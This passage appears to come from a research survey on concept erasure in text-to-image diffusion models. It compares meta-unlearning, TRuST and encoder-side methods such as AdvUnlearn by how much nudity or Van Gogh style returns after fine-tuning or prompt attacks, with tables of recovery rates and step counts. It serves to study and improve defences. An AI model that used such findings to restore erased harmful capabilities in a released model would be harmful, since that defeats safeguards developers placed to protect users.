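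Making $\|g_f\|_2^2$ small weakens the attacker's gradient, which slows relearning. Making $g_f^{\top}g_r$ negative means that a small gradient step that lowers the loss on the concept raises the loss on the other images. For example, if $g_f = (1, 0)$ and $g_r = (-0.5, 1)$, a step of size 0.1 along $-g_f$ lowers the loss on the concept by about 0.1 and raises the loss on the other images by about 0.05.

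The researchers added this objective to six versions of denoiser-side methods, then trained each resulting model on images of nudity or on harmless images. Each cell below gives the share of test images with nudity, first without and then with the defence. Stable Diffusion 1.4 without unlearning produces nudity in 97.2% of test images. $\eta$ is the strength in the ESD loss.

| Method | Before further training | After 300 steps on nudity | After 300 steps on harmless images |
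|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, $\eta = 1$ | 6.3% / 0% | 53.5% / 38.0% | 14.8% / 4.2% |
| ESD-u, $\eta = 3$ | 3.5% / 0% | 35.9% / 26.1% | 6.3% / 2.8% |
| ESD, whole U-Net, $\eta = 3$ | 6.3% / 0% | 59.9% / 35.9% | 14.8% / 5.6% |
| SDD | 1.4% / 0% | 53.5% / 35.2% | 18.3% / 7.8% |
| UCE | 16.9% / 1.4% | 57.8% / 43.0% | 26.8% / 4.2% |
| RECE | 4.9% / 4.2% | 22.5% / 15.5% | 7.8% / 5.6% |

The defence works well for users who mean no harm. After harmless training, nudity stayed below 8% with every method, and example images of ordinary subjects looked about as good as those made without the defence. Before any further training, adding the meta objective changed FID by less than 3 points.

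The defence mostly just delays deliberate relearning. In another test with ESD on the whole U-Net, 50 training steps on a more varied set of nudity images restored nudity in 32.4% of generated images without the defence and 2.1% with it. But with the defence, the rate rose to 26.1% after 100 steps and 38.0% after 200. Liu and Zhang needed only minutes for a few hundred steps, so the delay would hardly hinder a determined attacker.

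The choice of unlearning method mattered at least as much as the defence. RECE without the defence ended at 22.5%, lower than any of the other five methods with it.

The damage to related abilities also fades. After one training step on nudity images, a UCE model with the defence could no longer draw a recognisable woman. Over the next 11 steps it recovered much of this ability, although the pictures remained poor. The paper doesn't test an attacker who also trains on ordinary images, which might prevent the damage altogether.

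Meta-unlearning does little against prompt attacks. Adding it to RECE lowered the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk only from 64.8% to 62.7%. A developer who releases weights would need other protection against these attacks.

### TRuST after a change to its weights

Mansi and colleagues tested whether nudity returns in a TRuST model after two kinds of changes to its weights. First they stored the weights with less precision. Unlearning can work through very small changes to the weights, and rounding might cancel some of them. On the I2P prompts, the attack success rate stayed between 0.8% and 1.0% at 32 bits and in two 16-bit formats. But this is a mild test, because many people already run image models at 16 bits. The paper does not test 8-bit or 4-bit formats, which round much more coarsely.

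The researchers then trained the model on 349 real images of nudity for 30 steps. The success rate on I2P rose from 0.27% to 0.38%, and images matched ordinary prompts slightly better. They call the recovery negligible, which is fair for this amount of training.

The test doesn't show that TRuST resists relearning better than other methods, because no other method went through it. Thirty steps may also be too few. Gao and colleagues report nudity rates only for runs of 50 steps or more, and some of their models changed a lot between 50 and 100. I2P is also an easy test to pass, since even the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces nudity for fewer than a fifth of its prompts. Training an ESD model in the same way would have shown whether the attack was strong enough to restore anything.

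### Does it help to change the encoder instead?

Customisation often trains the denoiser but not the text encoder. Such training can directly disturb an unlearning edit to the denoiser, but it leaves an edit to the encoder unchanged. However, encoder-side unlearning leaves the denoiser able to draw the concept, so an attacker doesn't need to teach it the concept again. Researchers have tested only parts of this argument.

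| Claim | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Harmless training can undo a denoiser edit | yes, by two groups |
| An encoder edit survives harmless training of the denoiser | only indirectly, by placing changed encoders in customised models |
| An encoder edit slows deliberate training of the denoiser | once, with one method and one style |
| Harmless training of the encoder can undo an encoder edit | no |
| The original encoder brings the concept back without training | follows from the unchanged denoiser |

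*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* tests whether deliberate training can restore an erased concept. The researchers removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, then tried to restore it by training a LoRA in the U-Net's attention layers while leaving all the existing weights unchanged. Training took 100 steps with one image each, so it used at most 100 of the 2,000 Van Gogh images they had generated with the original model.

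AdvUnlearn, the only encoder-side method, held up far better than the others. Its share of images without the style fell from 92% to 72.5%. For four denoiser-side methods, ESD, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune, the share ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. UCE's share started at only 43.5%, so it could not fall as far. For CeFlune, the paper's own denoiser-side method, the share fell from 99% to 0%.

CeFlune's collapse is surprising because five attacks that left the weights unchanged had a lower average success rate against it (23.7%) than against any of the other eight methods, including STEREO (28.1%) and AdvUnlearn (30.1%). Good resistance to prompts, images and chosen noise evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to further training.

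The paper does not explain AdvUnlearn's result. One possible reason is that denoiser-side methods leave the embedding of "Van Gogh" intact, so training only has to reconnect it to the style. AdvUnlearn's encoder no longer produces the usual embedding, so the LoRA has to learn to connect a new one to the style. This would take longer but may still be possible. The rate had dropped by almost 20 points when training stopped, and a longer run would show whether it keeps falling.

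The 72.5% result offers little protection against a deliberate attacker, who can restore the original encoder instead of training. It matters more for people who keep the encoder they were given.

An encoder edit is most promising with ordinary customisers, because they have no reason to replace the encoder. It could still fail. Training changes how the denoiser responds to embeddings, so an embedding that used to be harmless may start to produce the concept. This may be why AdvUnlearn's encoder was much weaker in DreamShaper than in the model it was trained with. No one seems to have repeated the experiment by Suriyakumar and colleagues with AdvUnlearn, TEA or another encoder-side method.

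Some customisation also trains the text encoder, which Liu and Zhang describe as an option in their DreamBooth set-up. Harmless training might then weaken an encoder edit just as it weakens a denoiser edit. The risk is probably greater for CLIP than for the large language models in newer systems, because training those takes more memory than most users have.

TEA's threat model excludes attackers who modify weights, so Farashah and colleagues leave resistance to relearning for future work. Adding meta-unlearning might make TEA's encoder harder to retrain.
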